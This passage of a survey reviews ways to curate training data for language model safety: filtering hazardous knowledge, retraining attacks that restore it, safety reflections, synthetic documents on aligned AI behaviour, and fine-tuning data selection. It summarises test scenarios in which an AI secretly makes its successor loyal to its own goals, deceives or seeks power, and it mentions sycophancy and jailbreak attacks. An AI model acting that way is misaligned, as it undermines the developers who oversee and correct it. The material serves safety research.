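The filter had the intended effect, and the effect grew with model size. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

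However, further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence is mixed. The share of the original training data needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models, while Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in their text models. The exact trend is uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues trained each protein model only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the measured loss in the largest model.

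These experiments suggest that filtering protects an open-weight model only as long as attackers lack the removed text. O'Brien has since warned on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution. A company that keeps its model's parameters private is in a better position because it can block retraining and check what users put in the prompt.

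### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to avoid this by keeping the unwanted text and controlling where the model stores what it learns from it. They reserved a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, these parameters belonged to 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

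Training then treats documents differently according to their labels:

| Document | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Changes only the reserved parameters |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | The software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled or doubtful | Can change every parameter, as in ordinary training |

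After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can work even when some documents on the unwanted subject are not labelled, because during training the reserved parameters soon become the part of the model that handles that subject. Unlabelled documents on the subject then mostly change those parameters, even though their updates are not restricted to them.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers removed the Spanish knowledge, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

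They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used the method to remove its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed training by about 5%. Its effect was no harder to undo than that of strict filtering, since in both cases the model needed 92 million tokens of further biology training to recover, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore that it still works when some biology text has not been labelled as such.

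These models are small, and biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, which is probably a far larger share than a real hazard would make up. Shilov and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and colleagues (2026) later found that this kind of removal became more effective as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using a related method in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though the aim was to remove unwanted behaviours that arise in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

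The method could also save a developer a second training run. The model has the hazardous knowledge until the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the developer could offer the original version to approved biologists and the version without that knowledge to everyone else.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic has published the results of an experiment, but the account does not cover what it filters for the Claude models it releases. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the weapons-related text that their fine-tuned classifier flagged. At the threshold they chose, the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

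(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The experiment shows that the classifier found relevant text, but it is weak evidence of how much filtering would limit a much more capable model. Chen and colleagues left retraining attacks to future work.

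Several developers, including OpenAI, have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company removes a narrow set of hazardous papers or most of a scientific field.

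### The case for keeping some toxic text

Toxicity filters, which remove insults, threats and hateful language, are older and more common than filters for hazardous knowledge. They also discard useful text. A forum where people describe abuse they have suffered contains many of the same words as the abuse itself. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which toxicity filtering lowered the quality of datasets and reproduced cultural biases, as the C4 blocklist did.

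A stronger objection is that a model may need to be trained on toxic text to avoid producing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a series of models trained on increasing amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic output at first, but they were also better at recognising toxicity, and their internal representation of it was less entangled with other features. This made toxic output easier to suppress with later training and other detoxification methods. Very large amounts of toxic text, however, seemed to make the models harder to control again.

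*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a safety filter as one of four steps in its method. O'Brien and colleagues report that both this study and the one on toxic text found that, after safety training, models that had learned from filtered text were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests of several *Safety Pretraining* models, filtering didn't consistently make the models harder to retrain for harmful purposes.

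Both studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so neither gives a large developer good reason to add toxic text on purpose. But their results do support testing a toxicity filter on a model that has been through safety training, because a test on the pretrained model would make the filter look better than it should.

### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering works for biology but can backfire for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because hazardous biology depends on knowledge, while toxicity is a disposition. A hazardous fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained on none of them is unlikely to infer it. A disposition, such as a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests, requires no rare information, because a model can learn the words from harmless text and the tendency from a few examples or a clever prompt.

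Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must know a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

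Their explanation also fits the results on toxicity. After token filtering, medical words are unfamiliar, so the model only has to refuse prompts containing words it has rarely seen. Toxic sentences mostly use common words, so a model needs examples to learn which combinations are toxic. However, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to answer questions on one and refuse the other.

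The distinction is still a hypothesis, and some targets are hard to classify. Much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming knowledge, so removing it would damage a coding assistant. Flattery is closer to a pure disposition, and the customer-support team would probably gain little by removing flattering web pages from the training data. The same doubt applies to proposals to filter out text about misbehaving AI systems, because these proposals aim to change how a model acts more than what it knows.

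## Adding and rewriting text to shape behaviour

Filtering works less well against bad habits than against rare knowledge. Curators can instead rewrite harmful documents to explain the harm, add examples of refusing requests or checking text for harm, or add documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

### Rewriting harmful pages

The safety filter in *Safety Pretraining* was one of four steps, and the other three use the harmful pages instead of discarding them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who all worked on that paper too, describe these steps and reuse the datasets in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*.

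In the first step, a language model with 8 billion parameters rewrites a harmful page. The model keeps the useful facts and adds an explanation of why the act described is dangerous and when it is acceptable to discuss it. A guide to breaking into someone's email might become an article on how such attacks work, why they are illegal and how a victim can recover the account.

The most harmful pages are rewritten as short conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes offers a safe alternative. These conversations go into the pretraining text, so the model learns from refusals before fine-tuning.

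In the last step, a program inserts a warning marker into harmful pages, with a 5% chance at each token. The model learns to predict the marker in harmful text. When the finished model answers a user, a search method called SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. This takes more computation than generating a single answer.

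A model that rewrites pages can drop facts or leave usable instructions in place. A curator should therefore compare a random sample of rewritten pages with the originals, especially on subjects where a small detail makes the text dangerous.

### Regular safety reflection

Even if a dataset contains no harmful text, a model trained on it can sometimes work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In that world, "drug B leads to heart failure" is a legitimate warning, but using the same fact in reverse, to recommend drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

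They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world's text. After fine-tuning, every model refused direct requests for harm. The table shows how often two kinds of attack got a harmful answer anyway.

| Training text | Attacker writes the start of the reply | After further fine-tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful answers rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
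| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful answers removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every harmful effect also removed the warnings, and accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The model with reflections scored 75%. Li and colleagues designed this world so that facts are easy to reverse, and they rewrote text with fixed templates, which is cruder than rewriting with a language model. The experiment therefore shows that models can infer harmful answers from safe text, but not how often this happens with real web pages.

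A safety reflection is a short verdict on the text before it. Software splits each page at sentence boundaries into passages of about 100 words. A small classifier judges each passage, and the software inserts the verdict after the passage, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The marker that ends a document follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Reflections are added to the fine-tuning responses in the same way.

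Li and colleagues then trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One model had reflections only in its fine-tuning data, and the other had them in pretraining as well. Including them in pretraining raised recall on unsafe responses from 80% to 91% but lowered precision from 98% to 95%. It also made the model's reflections harder to remove by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

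After similar fine-tuning, the released *Safety Pretraining* model gave harmful answers to more than 75% of test requests, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. The model with reflections gave harmful answers far less often. Because the two models differ in their training data and fine-tuning, this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of reflections than the previous one.

The protection also depends on the company that hosts the model. In these tests, the company mixed about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's fine-tuning data and made every reply begin with a reflection. Without those two measures, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning. The method is therefore much less useful for open-weight models, whose users can skip both measures.

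### Documents about AI systems that behave well

Web text contains many descriptions of AI, from stories about the murderous computer HAL 9000 to research papers on deceptive models. A language model trained on this text might behave like the systems it describes when told it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Its pretrained baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

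The team built the test first, using Claude Opus 4.5 to write 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety and another 1,503 based on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. To check the questions, the team gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under normal instructions and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI.

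For each article question, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and they explain why the AI rejected the other option. They total about 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. Two commercial models produced text for about $500 per billion tokens. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those test whether the effect spreads to other situations.

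The synthetic text made up about 1% of the mix, with 5 billion tokens added in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. For a separate model, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI. The filter removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or a combination such as "robot" and "dangerous". The team adjusted the list until it caught all 230 labelled examples of conflict between humans and intelligent machines or other beings. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, the latter including a news story about a public meeting on military ethics. The team replaced the removed documents with repeats of others.

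The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and was then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless when answering.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
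| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding aligned examples helped far more than filtering. When both were used, the model chose the misaligned action 4% of the time before post-training and 7% afterwards, so filtering brought only a small further gain. That gain is hard to justify if it means discarding a tenth of the documents, most of which contain nothing about AI misbehaving in the ways the test measures.

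In the third row, the model trained on added misaligned examples did worse than the baseline before post-training but, oddly, better after it. This improvement over the baseline appeared only when the examples were present throughout training. When the team added them only in midtraining, or in a short stage after it, the rate after post-training was 42% or 43%, well above the baseline.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* offers one possible explanation, since it found that early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress later. But the misalignment rate of Tice and colleagues' model had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the model was still training on misaligned examples and had received no safety training. They have no clear explanation for this, and the result doesn't justify deliberately adding misaligned text.

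### How much the result shows

Tice and colleagues measured what their 6.9-billion-parameter models would choose, rather than what they could carry out, because models of that size are too weak for most realistic tests of deception or sabotage. A model that picks the right option from two may still behave badly during a long task with real tools. The models had also practised the multiple-choice format on a billion tokens during midtraining.

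The synthetic documents also closely match the test. The textbook questions rule out simple memorisation, but they cover many of the same themes, such as deception and power-seeking. When the team used stories instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, the models did much worse on the test. Much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, and they rarely involve high stakes. A curator who wants a particular behaviour should therefore describe it directly in realistic situations, rather than rely on general stories about friendly machines.

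Other models of about the same size scored similarly to the 9%. Ai2's OLMo 2, which went through no such procedure, scored 8% under the same instruction, and Olmo 3 scored 13%. Both had more extensive training, so the baseline's 34% may reflect weak post-training as well as harmful web text. The team's post-training left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests. A developer with better post-training might gain less from the added documents.

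The added text may also have reduced general ability. The baseline averaged 49% over seven benchmarks, and the model with aligned examples throughout averaged 45%. The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000 each, so some of the difference could be chance.

The effect survived further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. However, it did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

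### Early or late

Developers who add text throughout pretraining must commit to it before they can test a finished model. Text added late is much easier to try and revise. Tice and colleagues used the article questions again to compare three schedules for adding the aligned documents.

| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After, without a system prompt | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
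|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The extra stage used a billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining to preserve what the model had already learned. Post-training undid some of the effect, but the result was still almost as good as adding ten times as much synthetic text throughout. At the prices given above, the documents would cost about $250 and the extra training less than $100, so a team with an existing base model can afford to try several versions.

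The methods in *Safety Pretraining* seem to need to start earlier in training. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and markers at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. The models trained without the added text were the least safe before fine-tuning, which again suggests that filtering alone is a poor way to change behaviour.

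With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further harmless fine-tuning on maths, starting after 20% worked best. SafeBeam generally worked best when the markers were there from the beginning, probably because the model had more training in predicting them. But against prompts that software had optimised to break the model's defences, SafeBeam did better when the markers were introduced after 20% or 60%.

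A model that starts later sees less of the added text, so these experiments don't completely separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of added text, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern. General ability barely changed, with benchmark averages between 35.6% and 37.2%. None of the schedules began in the last tenth of training, where Tice and colleagues succeeded with the fewest resources.

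A late addition can also wear off quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 2,500 synthetic documents that present concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. A template randomly combined 50 institutions, 40 fields, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning, and a language model wrote a document for each combination. The documents repeated key phrases in many settings. In a separate experiment, documents that tied this concern to AI assistants had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare alone.

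On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model scored 77%. A model trained on a similar number of questions and answers about animals scored 40%. After both models were trained on 2,500 unrelated instruction-tuning examples, they scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, the gap was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only 0.19 million. The scores also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the documents, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. Documents written by Gemini raised the score more than documents that Grok or Claude wrote from the same template. Gemini's documents may have been better, or the judge may give higher scores to ideas and phrases like its own. Training on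 model-written text can also pass on traits of the writing model that a reader would not notice.

The template also states that a randomly chosen institution has "confirmed" a claim, so the documents report research that nobody carried out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective, but developers who want an honest model should be reluctant to use them, since the model may repeat the false findings to users. They can put the same lesson in an essay or an openly fictional case instead. Before training, a curator can search the documents for named institutions and statistics, and read a random sample for claims that should not be there.

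The effect of the documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training lasted through about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, whereas the advantage from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as much synthetic text and trained a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

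For documents that describe good behaviour, it is sensible to try adding them late in training first, provided the team measures the result after all post-training is complete. The 1% rate in the table above, for example, would have been a very misleading guide to the finished model. Adding markers and reflections early makes more sense, because the model has to learn to produce them reliably.

### Letting a model curate its successor's text

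All of these methods use an existing model to judge or write training text. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes repeating this process. A developer trains a model, has it score every document against written principles, deletes the documents that fail and trains a new model on the rest. The new model then scores the remaining text for the next round. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to help filter the data for Llama 3, which is one step of this kind, but Young reports no experiments with repeated rounds.

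If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 50%, three rounds would leave 12.5%. This assumes that each model catches things its predecessor missed. If successive models miss the same cases, later rounds won't remove them. A filter also usually finds the obvious cases first, leaving harder ones for later rounds.

The cycle has to stop eventually because it only deletes documents. The latest model then approves of all its own training text, but this is weak evidence of quality, since vague principles can produce a bad collection that the model accepts, and even an empty collection would pass.

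Mistaken deletions accumulate in the same way. If each round removes 5% of the harmless documents on a subject, ten rounds remove 40% of them. The losses would probably fall on unusual dialects, minority opinions and frank discussion of abuse, which filters already tend to misjudge. Each new model would also have been trained on less of that writing, and might rate what remains as even more unusual. This narrowing could be hard to spot in the final collection, because every surviving document looks acceptable.

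Young suggests a gentler version in which the model compares pairs of documents and the developer changes how often each appears. A document's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. No document disappears at once, but small preferences still compound. If two documents start with equal weight and one wins 60% of its comparisons in every round while the other wins 50%, the first will appear about six times as often after ten rounds.

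It is also unclear whether a model trained on clean text can still recognise harmful text. Young expects harmful text to stand out as unusual. Sam and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because their models' internal activity separated safe from unsafe pages more clearly when the rewritten harmful material was introduced earlier in training. Judging documents one at a time also misses harmless texts that become dangerous in combination, such as a chemistry textbook and an equipment catalogue.

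Young argues that people can at least read the final collection, which is easier than interpreting a model's parameters. They would also need to read the deleted documents to see any narrowing. Ten rounds at the size Tice and colleagues used would cost about $350,000, not including the cost of scoring the documents, so a first test should use much smaller models. The team could set aside a few hundred acceptable documents from each subject and dialect, have every new model score them, and stop when the share that passes begins to fall.

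## Choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning

Pools of request-and-response pairs for supervised fine-tuning rarely exceed a few million items, so a team can often have a language model read every pair. Selection can involve scoring the quality of each response, scoring the difficulty of each request, removing near copies, balancing the tasks, and writing new examples to fill gaps.

A judge model scores the quality of each prompt-response pair against written criteria, for example from 0 to 5. Finding near-duplicates requires embeddings as well as MinHash, because two customers can ask for the same thing in entirely different words. *ALMA* (2024) describes sorting 100 million synthetic prompts into a million groups of similar prompts. Each round of training takes one unused prompt from each of, say, 50,000 groups, so that common requests don't crowd out rare ones.

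A quality cut-off can change the mix of tasks in a dataset. Suppose a pool of 10,000 support exchanges has 8,000 simple questions and 2,000 technical ones. If 40% of the simple answers and 10% of the technical answers pass the cut-off, 3,200 simple and 200 technical examples remain, and the technical share falls from 20% to about 6%. Taking the best 30% of each group would keep the share at 20%, but 400 of the 600 technical answers would be below the cut-off. The team would do better to rewrite those 400. It also has to write the refund cases missing from the pool.

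### Measuring difficulty

A model learns little from a request that it already answers well. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is a score meant to identify more useful examples. It measures how much the request x helps a model predict the response y:

IFD = ppl(y|x) / ppl(y).

Here ppl is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A response's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

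Take the reply "Five to seven days", and suppose each word is one token.

| Text before the reply | Probability of each token | Perplexity of the reply | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.66 | |
| "How long do refunds take?" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| "What are your opening hours?" | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 | 6.73 | 1.19 |

The question about refunds halves the perplexity. A value above 1, as in the last row, means that the request made the reply harder to predict, usually because the two don't belong together. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore discards everything above 1 and keeps the highest scores below it. The same group's original version, *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses the ratio of the logarithms of the two perplexities instead, which gives 0.6 for the refund question. Both scores cross 1 at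 the same point, but they can rank examples differently.

A score just below 1 can mean either that the request is hard or that the reply is so generic it would fit almost any request. The support company's pasted template could score as "difficult" for the second reason, so it makes sense to read a sample of the top-scoring examples before training on them.

### The claim that a few good examples suffice

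In 2023, several papers reported that a small, carefully chosen dataset could beat a much larger one. The best known is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote another 200 themselves. People who compared answers to 300 prompts judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples with answers from an older OpenAI model.

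Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it. Adding just 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%.

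However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. The prompts were mostly open-ended, so style probably counted for more than it would in mathematics or programming.

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT instead of a human curator to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. Of the 52,002 examples, 9,229 scored at least 4.5. In a human comparison on 160 prompts, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on these examples won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times against one trained on the full set. But it scored lower on MMLU (46.1% compared with 47.9%). Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with IFD. Their model trained on about 5% of Alpaca beat the one trained on the full set in human comparisons, but scored lower on MMLU (36.5% compared with 41.7%).

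Alpaca was also an easy dataset to improve, since many of its answers were wrong or irrelevant. The same methods might help much less with a dataset that had already been cleaned.

### Random selection from larger pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested this on two larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples) and the English part of WildChat (about 440,000). They tried six methods that don't need a stronger outside model as judge. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples, then compared the resulting models with models trained on five random draws of the same size. The table gives average scores for the models trained on OpenHermes examples, on tests of reasoning, maths, code, knowledge and instruction following.

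| Training examples | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.0 to 59.3 | 51.6 to 54.0 |
| Highest IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 |
| Highest cross-entropy (least predictable text) | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Highest cross-entropy within each group of similar requests | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| DiverseEvol (examples least like those already chosen) | 59.6 | 53.5 |
| Selected by length within each group | 58.2 | 56.2 |
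| The whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 |

None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection on either pool. With one run per method, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, and one method scored about a point higher than the best random draw for Qwen2 on WildChat. But a team would have to weigh any such gain against the computing time. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight GPUs, whereas a random draw takes seconds. *Chasing Random* (2024) also argues that strategies for selecting instructions fail to generalise.

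A random sample keeps roughly the same mixture of tasks as the pool, which may explain why it does so well. Xia and colleagues found that choosing the best-scoring examples within groups of similar requests, instead of from the whole pool, improved six of eight results. They did not test judge-based filters such as AlpaGasus because of the cost, which has since fallen, so judging quality may still be useful. Their results show that a new selection method should have to beat several random samples before a team pays for it.

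### Filtering questions and filtering answers

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on individual steps, from more than 1,000 experiments on data for maths, code and science. For most experiments, the researchers built a set of 31,600 questions and answers, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on it each time, and averaged the model's scores over eight tests. A stronger "teacher" model wrote the answers, including the reasoning.

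The choice of questions had a large effect. The best source of programming questions gave an average of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. The team also filtered questions within the best sources. For code, they kept the questions that a language model rated hardest. For maths and science, they kept those that drew the longest answers from a language model. Compared with random selection, this filtering raised the average by about 4% for maths and 6% for code.

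Filtering the answers brought no clear gain. The team generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. For maths, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random half and 41.9 for all 63,200. Other filters scored highest for code and science, but none improved results enough to justify discarding data. One possible reason is that a wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. A filter for correctness also tends to remove the hardest questions, which the teacher most often gets wrong.

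Removing duplicate questions made little difference either. For science, average scores stayed between 34.2 and 36.2 across nine combinations of deduplication and repeated answering. Guha and colleagues settled on 16 answers per question, which let them build a set of 1.2 million examples from far fewer questions. They also found that models trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than models trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on several of the tests.

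These results qualify LIMA's claim about quantity, because scores rose steadily as the datasets grew from 316 examples to 31,600. A mixture of the two best code sources averaged 41.3, while a mixture of sixteen averaged only 36.4. This seems to conflict with the evidence for variety, but the team added sources in order of rank, so the larger mixture also contained worse questions. All eight tests were on maths, code or science, and a general assistant has to handle far more. Variety is most useful when it covers tasks that users will bring to the model.

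### Balancing quality and tasks

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection from start to finish, using two public datasets, the 940,000-example mix for Tülu 3 and the 1.1 million examples of SmolTalk. Llama 3.3 70B labelled every example with its task, the quality of the request and the quality of the response. The datasets complement each other. In Tülu, 95% of the examples have a single turn and maths is the largest task, whereas 70% of SmolTalk is longer conversations, with more editing and creative writing.

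They first selected examples on quality alone, from samples of about 100,000 from each dataset. They kept the best-scoring examples, about 80,000 in total, but only 12% of these were requests for information, compared with 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this set scored 48.8% on a programming test, below the models trained on either sample (50.6% and 52.4%).

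They then relaxed the quality thresholds slightly to bring back about 3,000 examples from the tasks that had shrunk. The programming score rose to 51.2%, and a maths score rose from 66.6% to 69.5%. Instruction following, which the change was also meant to help, fell from 64.4% to 63.9% in this model but improved in a smaller one. The unfiltered SmolTalk sample still had the best overall average.

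The second recipe, applied to the full datasets, produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The Llama model trained on it averaged 51.6, compared with 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tülu. The lead over SmolTalk is too small to mean much, especially since the published results list identical scores for two different tests in every column, probably because of a copying error. The main comparison also doesn't include a random mixture of the two datasets of the same size as TuluTalk. The safest conclusion is that Djuhera and colleagues removed 14% to 27% of the examples without a noticeable overall loss.

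### Problems with a single quality score

Selecting examples from a whole pool by a single score shrinks the share of tasks that score lower on average. Filtering Alpaca by ChatGPT's scores removed 88% of its programming examples, compared with 82% of all examples. The model trained on the remaining examples matched or beat the full-data model on 22 of 29 skills, but programming was among the exceptions. An average can hide such a loss, so an evaluation should report each task separately. Comparing each task's share of the data before and after selection is a quicker check and requires no training.

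Some scores also depend on length. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by cross-entropy favoured long answers to simple requests, while selecting by IFD produced very short requests, averaging 42 tokens in OpenHermes. Qwen2 scored 72% on a test of school maths before fine-tuning, at least 81% after training on any random sample from OpenHermes, and 55% after training on the examples with the highest cross-entropy. Long examples aren't always harmful. Among the 10,000-example sets, the one selected by length within groups gave Llama 3 its best results. The warning sign is that a model's answers grow longer and win more comparisons while its scores on questions with fixed answers stay flat or fall.

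The third problem is that the selected examples reflect the judge's preferences. If the judge gives higher marks to answers with headings and a cheerful opening, the trained model will copy the habit. A judge related to the first will then overrate the model. Chen and colleagues chose the AlpaGasus data with ChatGPT and relied mainly on GPT-4, from the same company, to evaluate the result. Their human comparisons supported the finding, but four in ten were ties. To detect this problem, a team can repeat the evaluation with a judge from another developer and have people compare a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

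### Targeted repair with A3

When a team already knows what is wrong with a model, it can build examples around that fault instead of ranking a general pool. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated this process in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their open-source agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and works through a loop:

1. It proposes a hypothesis about which kinds of request cause the failure, changing at most two things from an earlier hypothesis.
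2. A tool called Bloom writes 20 harmful requests that fit the hypothesis. The agent also creates 20 harmless counterparts by replacing the harmful parts.
3. The target model answers them all, and the agent uses the failure rates to choose the next hypothesis.
4. After ten rounds, the agent divides the hypotheses into sets for training and validation, and sets aside about a tenth of them, chosen to be unlike the rest, for a final test.
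5. It fine-tunes the model, checks the results, changes the mixture or the training settings, and tries again.

Ten rounds produced 50 to 60 hypotheses, which led to at least 1,000 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. The agent also included ordinary requests, paired with the target model's own earlier answers, to preserve the model's general ability. It aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general tests, and as few needless refusals as possible.

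Zhang and colleagues applied A3 to three faults in Qwen2.5-7B: sycophancy, taking sides on political questions, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one prompt. The sycophancy failure rate fell to 5.3% on the hypotheses set aside for testing, and from 68% to 42% on an independent test. The two tests measure different things, but the gap suggests that the repair worked best on requests like those the agent had written. Scores on two general tests barely changed.

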